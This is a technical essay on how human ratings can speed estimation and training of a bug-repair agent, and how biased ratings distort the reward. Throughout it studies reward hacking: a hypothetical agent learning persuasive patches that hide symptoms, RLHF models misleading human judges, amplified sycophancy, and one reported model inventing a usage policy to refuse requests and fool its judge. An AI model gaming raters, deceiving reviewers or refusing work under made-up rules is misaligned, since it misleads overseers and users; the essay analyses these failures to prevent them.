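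For the repair agent, the method would subtract the reviewers' measured bias from their approval rate across all ratings, which is equivalent to setting λ close to 1. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but its variance is 0.0046, only slightly below the 0.0048 from outcomes alone. If the correlation between ratings and outcomes were below about 0.48, the variance would be higher than if the ratings were ignored, because estimating the bias would add more noise than the large pool of ratings removed.

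*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by choosing λ from the data, which it calls power tuning. For an average, this gives the same estimate as the control variate. The coefficient is smaller by a factor of 1 + n/N because the formula compares the checked cases with the unchecked ones instead of with all cases. With many checked cases, the tuned method is never worse than using the ground-truth outcomes alone.

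Simulations in PPI++ show why tuning matters. The true values had a variance of 1, and the predictions were those values plus noise. With a large pool of predictions, the variance formula implies that noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the untuned method no better than the labels alone, while tuning halves the variance. With a standard deviation of 2, the untuned method has about four times the variance of the labels alone, while the tuned method has 20% less. The simulated intervals followed this pattern. PPI++ also applies the correction to loss functions, which extends the method from averages to quantities such as regression coefficients.

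*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator to evaluate AI outputs and notes that it stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictor is biased. The company could therefore replace raw ratings with any prediction that combines them with other information, such as patch size, as long as it trained the predictor on separate data. A better predictor would lower the floor, and a bad one would do little harm once the company tuned λ.

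Statisticians who work with missing data use a closely related method called doubly robust estimation. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, write a version of it as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[f_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-f_i)\right]$$

where M is the total number of cases, f_i is the predicted outcome, π_i is the probability of checking case i, and ξ_i is 1 if somebody checks it and 0 otherwise. The company would start with a prediction for every repair, perhaps 0.76 for approved ones and 0.22 for rejected ones. It would then add the prediction errors on the checked repairs, using inverse-probability weights. With 50 random checks out of 2,000, each error counts 40 times. The name "doubly robust" means that the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the checking probabilities are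 correct. A company that sets the probabilities itself knows them, so it is protected against bad predictions. The probabilities can also differ between repairs, so the company could check some kinds more often than others.

### Savings in practice

Published savings have mostly been modest. In these studies human judgments are the ground truth and a machine supplies the cheap signal.

Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. Their cheap signals were automatic metrics that compare a system's text with a reference text, mostly by counting shared words. The control variate reduced the number of human judgments they needed by only 7% to 13%.

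Part of the problem was that the metrics judged individual answers poorly. They ranked whole systems fairly well, but for one question-answering system, the metric's correlation with human judgments of single answers was only 0.31. The company's reviewers could have the same weakness. Their approval rates might track success rates across different agents even if their approvals are a poor guide to which of one agent's repairs will last. The ratings reduce noise only to the extent that they correlate with outcomes across that agent's repairs.

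The other problem was noise in the human judgments, since people often disagreed about the same text. Let γ be the variance from this disagreement, divided by the variance in true quality, and let ρ_q be the correlation between the metric and true quality. Then each judgment does the work of

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho_q^2+\gamma}$$

judgments without the metric. For several of the questions that Chaganty and colleagues asked, γ was close to 1. At that value even a perfect metric would only double the value of each judgment. Asking people to correct a summary instead of scoring its overall quality reduced γ from 1.00 to 0.36.

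Errors in the repair company's outcomes would have a similar effect. Suppose the company uses the monitor that passes 10% of broken repairs and fails 20% of sound ones. If the monitor's errors are unrelated to the ratings, the correlation between ratings and measured outcomes falls from 0.50 to about 0.34, and the largest possible saving falls from 25% to 12%. Even perfect ratings could save only 47%. The control variate would also estimate the monitor's pass rate of 0.52 rather than the true success rate.

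Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, used AI evaluators to reduce the number of human votes needed to compare two language models. They tested this on two public collections of human preferences, Chatbot Arena and MT Bench. The table shows the average share of human votes saved.

| AI evaluator | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
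| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork, after further training on human votes | 24.8% | 12.6% |

The saving equals the squared correlation, so 12.2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 and 24.8% to about 0.50. The hypothetical reviewers are therefore as informative as the best evaluator in this study. Zhou and colleagues trained each version of Skywork without votes on the language model it would later help evaluate, so the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar model. A company with a year of ratings and outcomes could train a predictor on them and use its predictions instead of raw approvals.

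Zhou and colleagues also found that the squared correlation predicted the reduction in error almost exactly, and that estimating λ from the same votes caused negligible bias. They suggest estimating the correlation from a small sample to decide whether the method is worthwhile. Fifty pairs are too few for a precise estimate. With that many, an estimated correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.26 to 0.68, which corresponds to savings of 7% to 47%.

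### The factor-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. This holds for any unbiased method and any number of judgments. The theorem covers yes-or-no judgments, and a slightly weaker version covers continuous scores.

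The limit arises because a judge can easily agree with the truth most of the time when most answers are correct. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time, but its correlation with the truth is zero and it saves no labels. A judge with the same 90% accuracy is most useful if its only mistakes are rejections of correct answers. It then rejects 20% of answers, half of them wrongly. The squared correlation is 0.44, so even this judge saves only 44% of the labels.

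In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on two AI benchmarks, the number of ground-truth labels needed fell by more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

The theory also covers crowdworkers who stand in for experts, so it applies to the company's reviewers. Their accuracy in judging repairs matters, not their ability to fix the bugs themselves. They judge 77% of repairs correctly, while the agent succeeds on 60%, so the factor-two limit doesn't apply yet. But the correlation of 0.5 between their ratings and the true outcomes already limits the saving to 25%.

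The limit could apply later if the agent improves, because the ratings would become less useful even if reviewers were just as careful. With a success rate of 90% and the same error rates, reviewers would be right about 86% of repairs, which is less often than the agent succeeds. Their correlation with outcomes would fall to about 0.39 and the largest saving to 15%.

### Choosing actions with ratings of any bias

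The same correction can help a company choose between repair strategies. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* uses it in a policy called machine learning-assisted upper confidence bound (MLA-UCB). For each strategy, the learner starts with a pool of easily obtained signals, called surrogate rewards, and receives another with each true reward.

The policy works as follows:

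1. Try each strategy four times to get initial estimates.
2. Estimate each strategy's true average with a control variate, using its own paired trials and pool of surrogates.
3. Add a margin for uncertainty based on the part of the reward that the surrogate can't predict.
4. Try the strategy with the highest total, then update the estimates and repeat.

With a large pool of surrogates, the margin is about √(1 − ρ²) times UCB's. For the earlier strategy that succeeded in 21 of 50 tries, the optimistic value was 0.56 from outcomes alone, and MIN-UCB could lower it to 0.52 only with a tight limit on the bias. The control variate gives 0.54 whatever the bias is, if the correlation is 0.5 and the approval rates are equal for the 50 new repairs and the 2,000 earlier ones. The earlier repairs must come from the same population as the new ones.

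The paper proves a matching limit on regret when the rewards and surrogates follow a joint normal distribution. Over T trials, the main part of the regret is

$$\sum_{k}\frac{2\Delta_k\log T}{\log\left(1+\dfrac{\Delta_k^2}{\sigma_k^2(1-\rho_k^2)}\right)}$$

where the sum covers the inferior strategies, Δ_k is how much worse strategy k is than the best one, and σ_k² is the variance of its reward. If the correlation is zero, this is the best possible result without surrogates. If it is 0.5, a strategy that is 10 percentage points worse than the best contributes about a quarter less regret. No policy that performs reasonably on every problem of this kind can do better in the long run. The pool of surrogates doesn't have to be huge, because its required size grows only slightly faster than log T.

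Repair outcomes are yes or no, so they don't follow a normal distribution. The paper also analyzes a version that tries each strategy on a large batch of cases at a time and proves a similar reduction in regret without assuming normal rewards.

In one simulation, the best of five options had the lowest average surrogate, 0, compared with 0.25 to 1 for the other four. MLA-UCB still had lower regret than UCB, and its regret fell roughly in proportion to the squared correlation. With at least 500 surrogates per option, MLA-UCB beat UCB whenever the squared correlation was above 0.1. In another simulation, a poor prediction model produced surrogates with almost no correlation, and MLA-UCB did about as well as UCB.

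A surrogate can help even if it carries no information about which option is better. In a test with real data, the learner had to choose between three commercial language models for answering exam questions. The surrogate was whether a fourth, freely available model got the same questions right, so it was identical for all three options. But it indicated whether a batch of questions was unusually hard, which helped the learner avoid underrating a good model that was given a hard batch. The average squared correlation was 0.15, and regret fell roughly in proportion. A video-recommendation test with a squared correlation of 0.07 had a correspondingly smaller gain.

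The company could use the same method to compare plain and polished repairs. Reviewers who overrate polished repairs by 0.20 would not reverse the ranking on average, because the company would correct each type's ratings using pairs of ratings and outcomes from that type. Without the ratings, the company would need about 370 outcomes of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 65% and 55%. With plenty of ratings and a correlation of 0.5 between ratings and outcomes within each type, it would still need about 280 of each.

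## How human bias enters the objective

So far the company has combined ratings and outcomes only to estimate quantities, mostly its agent's success rate. A bad choice of λ makes the estimate wrong, but the company still wants repairs that last, and it can recalculate the estimate later with a smaller λ. If λ shrinks as outcomes accumulate, so does the error from the ratings' bias.

Training the agent on ratings is different. Suppose the reward for each repair is

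$$r = (1-w)\,Y + w\,R$$

where Y is the outcome and R the rating, each scored 0 or 1 as before, and w is a fixed weight. If one way of repairing bugs has a true success rate V and reviewers overrate it by b, its ratings average V + b and its reward averages

$$(1-w)V + w(V+b) = V + wb$$

The agent therefore learns to maximize success plus w times the reviewers' bias. This sum doesn't depend on the number of ratings, so more data only helps the agent find the policy that maximizes the sum. A company that ranked repair strategies by weighted averages with a constant λ would have the same problem, because each average would converge to V + λb.

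### An honest repair and a persuasive patch

Suppose the agent can handle a bug with an honest repair, which fixes the cause, or a persuasive patch, which hides the symptom and comes with a confident explanation. The repair succeeds 60% of the time, and reviewers approve it 70% of the time. The patch succeeds 45% of the time, but reviewers approve it 90% of the time.

| Weight on ratings, w | Average reward, honest repair | Average reward, persuasive patch |
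|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| 0.20 | 0.620 | 0.540 |
| 0.43 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

The patch has the higher expected reward when w exceeds 0.43. At w = 0.50 the difference is small, so a company that tried each option 100 times and kept the one with the higher average reward would choose the patch about 69% of the time. After 10,000 tries of each, it would almost always choose the patch. If it used outcomes alone, it would choose the honest repair about 98% of the time after only 100 tries of each.

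The general rule follows from the formula for the average reward. If option A has the higher true success rate, option B wins when V_B + wb_B is greater than V_A + wb_A, which rearranges to

$$w\,(b_B-b_A) > V_A-V_B$$

The choice flips when w times the bias gap exceeds the true gap. Here the bias gap is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 and the true gap is 0.15, so the choice flips when w exceeds 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. A bias that is the same for every repair cancels out, however large it is, as long as each repair gets one rating. If reviewers rated every step, a constant bonus would favor repairs with more steps.

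Even an unequal bias can be harmless. Reviewers who approve 89% of successes and 42% of failures of every kind overrate bad options more than good ones. But their approval rate, 0.42 + 0.47V, still rises with the success rate V, so no weight can put the worse option ahead. These reviewers would approve only 63% of the persuasive patches. For 90% of those patches to be approved, reviewers must approve at least 82% of the ones that fail. Bias is dangerous when reviewers' error rates change with the kind of repair, because the agent chooses which kind to make.

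### How much the agent can lose

The same reasoning limits the damage when the agent has many policies to choose from. Let V(π) be the true success rate of policy π and b(π) its bias. Let π* be the policy with the highest success rate and π_w the one with the highest combined reward. Since π_w has the highest combined reward,

$$V(\pi_w)+w\,b(\pi_w) \;\geq\; V(\pi^*)+w\,b(\pi^*)$$

Moving the success rates to one side gives

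$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_w) \;\leq\; w\,[\,b(\pi_w)-b(\pi^*)\,] \;\leq\; w\,(b_{\max}-b_{\min})$$

The loss in true performance is at most w times the range of the bias across policies. With w = 0.50 and a range of 0.35, the company could lose at most 17.5 percentage points and actually loses 15. With w = 0.20, the limit is 7 points, but the company loses nothing because the bias doesn't change which policy it chooses.

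The range has to cover every policy the agent could reach, including ones nobody has seen yet. A company that measures its reviewers' bias on today's repairs and puts that range into the formula may get a limit that is much too low.

### Why optimization finds the bias

An optimizer keeps the policies that score highly. A policy can score highly because it is good or because reviewers overrate it.

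Suppose there are many options, each with a quality and a bias drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is quality plus 0.5 times bias. Its variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, of which quality contributes 1 and bias 0.25. For normal variables, an option with score S has on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid S]=\frac{1}{1.25}\,S=0.8\,S \qquad \mathbb{E}[0.5\cdot\text{bias}\mid S]=\frac{0.25}{1.25}\,S=0.2\,S$$

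so a fifth of the winner's expected score is bias. With 10 options, the winner scores about 1.7 on average, of which 0.34 is bias. With 1,000 options it scores about 3.6, of which 0.72 is bias. The share stays the same, but the amount of bias grows as the search gets wider. Across all the options the average bias is zero, so a random sample of them would show nothing wrong.

In this example the winner's quality also rises, from about 1.4 to 2.9, so a wider search still helps. Whether it helps in other cases depends on how the errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward equal to true utility plus an independent error. If extreme errors are rare enough, as with a normal distribution, selecting for ever higher reward leads to ever higher utility, provided utility has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values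 are much more common, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error, and the selected options are no better on average than random ones.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are AI models that predict human judgments, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also note that real errors are probably not independent of quality. Approve-or-reject ratings can't be heavy-tailed because they stay between 0 and 1. But a persuasive patch breaks the assumption that errors are independent of quality, because effort put into the explanation may leave less for the fix.

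### Evidence that training increases the bias

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People rate or compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the language model toward answers the reward model scores highly.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested whether the direction of a reward model's bias predicts how optimization changes sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept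 the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others.

Those scores came from reward models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people. They trained language models on two tasks with known right answers:

- **Question answering.** The model read a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The reward came from a reward model, trained either on human judgments of similar arguments or on general human preferences between chatbot answers.
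- **Programming.** The model wrote a program, and the reward was 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The truth was whether the program passed every test, about 34 per problem.

Thirty-five paid judges then evaluated the arguments within three minutes, and 10 paid programming students evaluated the programs within ten minutes. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training.

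| Task | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test a student thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the model misled people much less. If the repair company's reviewers similarly went from approving 42% of failures to 60%, their bias would rise from 0.10 to 0.17 without any change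 in the success rate.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far these results apply to ordinary training. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. When they reran the original setup, the language model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

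They then repeated the version with the general reward, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they went back to the shortened passages with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the new model or reasoning format also mattered. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't retrain the model.

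Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that shortened inputs are common in practice and that a judge without the passage is like a person who has no time to read it. The question-answering result is poor evidence about a well-built training process, but fair evidence about what happens when the model can't do the task and the rater can't check the answer. The company's reviewers are partly in that position, since none of them can see whether a repair will last a month. The programming result is more relevant to the company, but nobody knows how much of the effect would remain if the inputs were restored.

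AI judges provide a cleaner test, because researchers can choose which judge's scores count as the truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a large one, then trained language models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the models' scores from them kept rising while their scores from the large judge began to fall. When the small judges reasoned first, both scores rose, but one model cheated by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on the large judge and on GPT-4.1, the default judge on a public benchmark. A second rater is therefore not enough protection if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

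### A thumbs-up in the reward

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, so OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

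In this notation, a larger w leaves less weight, 1 − w, on the signal that opposes the bias. OpenAI adds that each change had looked beneficial individually, which can happen under the flip rule. If three changes each put a weight of 0.15 on approval, the honest repair would stay ahead when the company tested each change separately. Together, the changes would put a weight of 0.45 on approval, and the persuasive patch would win.

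Before the release, OpenAI had shown the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. That response came from the same kind of judgment as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal a bias in that judgment. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

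User feedback can also work well with enough supervision. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding agent on the reactions of real users, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

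Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get things done. The argument is more convincing when the measure is whether an edit stays in the code, which is close to an outcome, than when it is an opinion the user gives on the spot.

### Rating after the consequences

Shrinking the bias gap can also keep the choice from flipping. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice immediately is rating a forecast of how things will turn out, and that the adviser can influence this forecast. To shrink the gap, their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for feedback.

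In the main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers who needed a product with a particular feature. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shoppers could not. An AI model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings for training. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose steadily while their true benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When the shoppers instead rated the advice after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

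Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. They scored utility, their measure of benefit, as −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right away (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
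| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on quick ratings, because people were about equally happy with both chatbots before they found out what they had bought, but not afterward.

Hindsight protects against a different kind of manipulation than MONA, whose overseers deliberately judge each action without seeing what it led to. MONA helps when the agent can game the outcome, as it could in the loan experiment. Hindsight helps when the agent can game the rater's forecast of that outcome, as in the shopping experiment, where the chatbot could influence which television a shopper chose but not the television's features. For the repair company, hindsight could mean replaying a month of recorded traffic against each repair before reviewers rate it. This would help only if the agent couldn't tamper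 with the replay, and only for failures that the recorded traffic would trigger.

### A small weight

If the company keeps immediate ratings in the reward, it can at least keep w small. For approve-or-reject ratings, this gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on measuring the bias of every policy. The worst possible competitor is a patch that reviewers always approve. To beat the honest repair, its success rate V has to satisfy

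$$(1-w)V+w > 0.60+0.10w \quad\Rightarrow\quad V > \frac{0.60-0.90w}{1-w}$$

| Weight on ratings, w | Lowest success rate that could still win |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 |

With w = 0.10, the success rate of an agent that maximizes the combined reward can't fall more than about 3 percentage points below that of the honest repair, however good the agent becomes at persuasion. The agent can still choose a patch over the honest repair at a small weight, but only when the two have similar success rates. A patch that succeeded 58% of the time and won approval 90% of the time would beat the honest repair at any w above 0.09, but the company's success rate would be only 2 points lower.

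The guarantee covers only the best policy for the reward, not what the agent has learned after limited training. Another drawback is that the ratings speed up learning much less at w = 0.10. Some ways of using ratings leave the best policy unchanged, but a plain weighted sum doesn't.

### A weight that shrinks

A natural compromise is to start with a large w, when the agent knows little and outcomes are scarce, and then reduce it to zero, which shrinks the limit on the loss to zero too. This guarantees that the final reward favors the right policy, but not that the agent will find it.

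An estimate has no memory, because the company can recalculate the average with a new weight. A trained policy does have a memory, in the sense that earlier rewards determine which actions it still tries. Suppose the company trains on ratings alone until the agent chooses the persuasive patch 99.99% of the time, then switches to outcomes alone. The agent now tries an honest repair about once in 10,000 episodes, so it rarely sees that honest repairs work better. In a simple policy with two options, each training step changes the agent's relative preference in proportion to

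$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where p is the probability of the patch and Δ is the difference in average reward. With p = 0.9999, p(1 − p) is about 0.0001. Getting back to an even split would take about 750 times as long as it would from p = 0.90. Shapira and colleagues find the same factor in their analysis, where optimization barely changes a behavior that the starting model almost always or almost never shows.

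With only two options, the agent would eventually recover, but with more complicated skills it may not. For example, an honest repair might require the agent to reproduce the bug and then use what it finds. An agent that has learned to write persuasive patches might start reproducing bugs before it knows how to use the results, and its success rate might fall from 45% to 40% because it has less time for the patch. Each small step toward honest repairs would lower the reward, even though the complete change would raise success to 60%. The agent is at a local optimum, a policy that is better than all similar policies but worse than a less similar one. If the company had started with outcomes, the agent might never have reached that local optimum.

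The company can avoid some of this by starting with w below the threshold (at most 0.43 in the example), so that the persuasive patch never gets a higher reward. But it doesn't know the threshold in advance, and the threshold falls if the agent gets better at persuasion. The company can also save earlier versions of the agent and restart from one of them when it lowers w, rather than continue with an agent that has already settled on patches.

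### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Many training methods subtract from the objective a penalty that grows as the agent's behavior moves away from its starting policy, on the assumption that reviewers' errors are tolerable on the kind of work they have already seen. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training methods leave the penalty out.

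If c is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each option's starting probability by e^(reward/c) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent starts with persuasive patches 10% of the time and the reward is the approval rate alone. With c = 1, their share rises only to 12%. With c = 0.1 it rises to 45%, and with c = 0.02 to almost 100%. The penalty limits how far the agent's behavior shifts but doesn't change the direction, and it limits good changes too. An agent trained on outcomes alone with c = 0.1 would still write persuasive patches 2.4% of the time.

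Experiments also give little support for the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues left it out by default because they had not seen it improve performance. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training on a flawed check happened to reduce cheating on its own. Adding a penalty of 0.3 canceled that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the model back toward the starting model's mix of good and bad answers. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may guarantee nothing. A policy can get a very high average reward by occasionally choosing an action with a mistakenly enormous score, while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

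Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a stronger guarantee for a different penalty. They start from the correlation ρ between the rating and the outcome under the starting policy. Measured in standard deviations, a rating is then ρ times the outcome plus a leftover part with variance 1 − ρ². A new policy can raise the average of that leftover part by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), where χ² (chi-squared) is the average squared relative change in the probability of each action. Any further rise in ratings has to come from better outcomes:

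$$\Delta_{\text{outcome}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{rating}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where both changes are in standard deviations. For the repair company, ρ is 0.5. Suppose training raises the approval rate from 70% to 80%. If the agent changed its behavior as little as possible to achieve this, χ² would be about 0.048, and the success rate must have risen by at least 2.9 percentage points. If χ² is above 0.064, the formula guarantees no improvement at all. An agent that doubles its share of persuasive patches from 10% to 20% already has a χ² of 0.11.

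The guarantee holds only for small changes, unless ratings and outcomes are closely correlated. In tasks with many steps, the penalty has to compare how often the two policies reach each situation as well as what they do there. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties of this kind worked better than the usual ones in simulations including traffic and blood-sugar control.

A more targeted option is to penalize only the behavior that reviewers overrate. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy more common. In the repair example with approval as the only reward, that penalty is 0.20 for each persuasive patch, which would keep the share of these patches at 10% and leave the agent free to improve in other ways. They haven't tested the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable detector for the behavior. They warn that an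 agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

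## Where to add human ratings in a reinforcement learner

Giving ratings a fixed share of the reward changes what the agent learns to pursue. Ratings can instead guide which actions the agent tries, with only outcomes used to judge those actions. If this guidance is phased out during training, the reviewers' bias affects how fast the agent learns but not what it learns to pursue.

Many reinforcement learners estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. Knox and Stone's TAMER instead learns a model Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how a person would rate action a in state s. Each rating is a training label for the action the person just watched. A TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating and doesn't plan ahead, because the person's judgment should already account for long-term effects.

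### Eight methods on one task

Knox and Stone tested eight ways to add Ĥ to an agent that learns Q from the task's own reward. The task was Mountain Car, in which a car starts between two hills and must rock back and forth to build momentum because it is too weak to drive straight up. The agent loses 1 point per time step until the car reaches the top, so a score of −100 means about 100 steps.

The rating models came from two of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents. One model was about average and the other was the best of the group. The learning algorithm was SARSA(λ), a standard method that updates Q after every step. Each run lasted 500 episodes, and each result averages at least 30 runs. Three of the methods multiplied the influence of the ratings by 0.98 after every episode, which leaves about 13% of it after 100 episodes.

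| Method | How the rating model enters | Decays? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added to the reward | Yes | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| 2 | Extra input to the estimate of Q | No | Worse than SARSA(λ) alone |
| 3 | Starting values of Q | No | Small, inconsistent gain |
| 4 | Added to Q in both action choice and learning | No | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| 5 | Extra action: "do what TAMER would do" | No | Helped with the best model, hurt with the average one |
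| 6 | Added to Q in action choice only | Yes | Highest total reward |
| 7 | TAMER picks the action with probability p, which starts at 1 | Yes | Second-highest total reward |
| 8 | Potential function that adds to the reward | No | Little effect |

Method 6, called action biasing, had the highest total reward over the 500 episodes with both rating models and roughly tied for the best performance at the end. Only methods 6 and 7 had a higher total reward than the best trainer's TAMER agent alone. The gains went beyond faster early learning. When Knox and Stone gave SARSA(λ) 1,000 episodes alone, almost all of the methods that had beaten it after 500 were still ahead.

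These results somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because for each method that needed a strength of influence, Knox and Stone tried four to six values and reported the best.

### Why action biasing worked

Knox and Stone noticed that three of the four worst methods (2, 3 and 5) changed the model of Q at the start, which may have spoiled settings they had tuned for the unchanged model. They also noticed that three of the four best (1, 6 and 7) pushed the agent toward the trainer's preferences and then slowly reduced that influence. Action biasing is also gentler than method 7, which gives TAMER complete control of some actions. With action biasing, a small difference in predicted ratings can't override a large difference in Q.

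The repair agent example shows why it matters whether ratings affect what the agent learns or only which action it chooses. The honest repair had 60% success and 70% approval, while the persuasive patch had 45% success and 90% approval. If the company adds ratings to the reward with a weight of 1, the agent learns a value of 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35 for the patch and 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 for the honest repair. These values stay inflated after the weight reaches zero, until the agent has learned from enough new outcomes to correct them.

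With action biasing, only outcomes update Q, so the patch's value stays near 0.45. Once the agent has accurate values for both options, it prefers the patch only while

$$0.45 + 0.90\beta > 0.60 + 0.70\beta$$

where β is the weight on ratings. This holds when β is above 0.75. If β starts at 1 and falls by 2% per episode, it drops below 0.75 after 15 episodes. If it starts at 10, that takes 129.

However, the agent can learn the value of honest repairs only by trying some. Suppose both value estimates start at 0 and the ratings steer the agent to patches every time. When the ratings fade, the estimate is 0.45 for the patch and still 0 for the honest repair, so the agent keeps choosing the patch unless it sometimes experiments. If both estimates start at 1 instead, the patch's falls toward 0.45 while the honest repair's stays at 1, so the agent soon tries an honest repair.

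In Mountain Car, nearly every method did better with low starting values. High starting values could only fall, so the actions that trainers favored looked worse as soon as the agent tried them. Low starting values make the ratings' influence last longer, which helps if the ratings are good but hurts if they favor persuasive patches.

### A second task and live training

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested methods 1, 4, 6 and 7 on Mountain Car and on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and method 7, which they renamed control sharing, beat both SARSA(λ) and TAMER on both tasks, in total reward and in final performance. These two methods were also the most robust to changes in the weight on the ratings. Adding ratings to the reward made no significant difference on cart pole, even at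 its best weight. Method 4, which affects both choice and learning, performed better than adding ratings to the reward but worse than action biasing and control sharing.

The second study therefore confirmed that ratings work better when they guide actions than when they change what the agent learns from each result. It didn't confirm that action biasing is better than control sharing, since neither clearly performed better.

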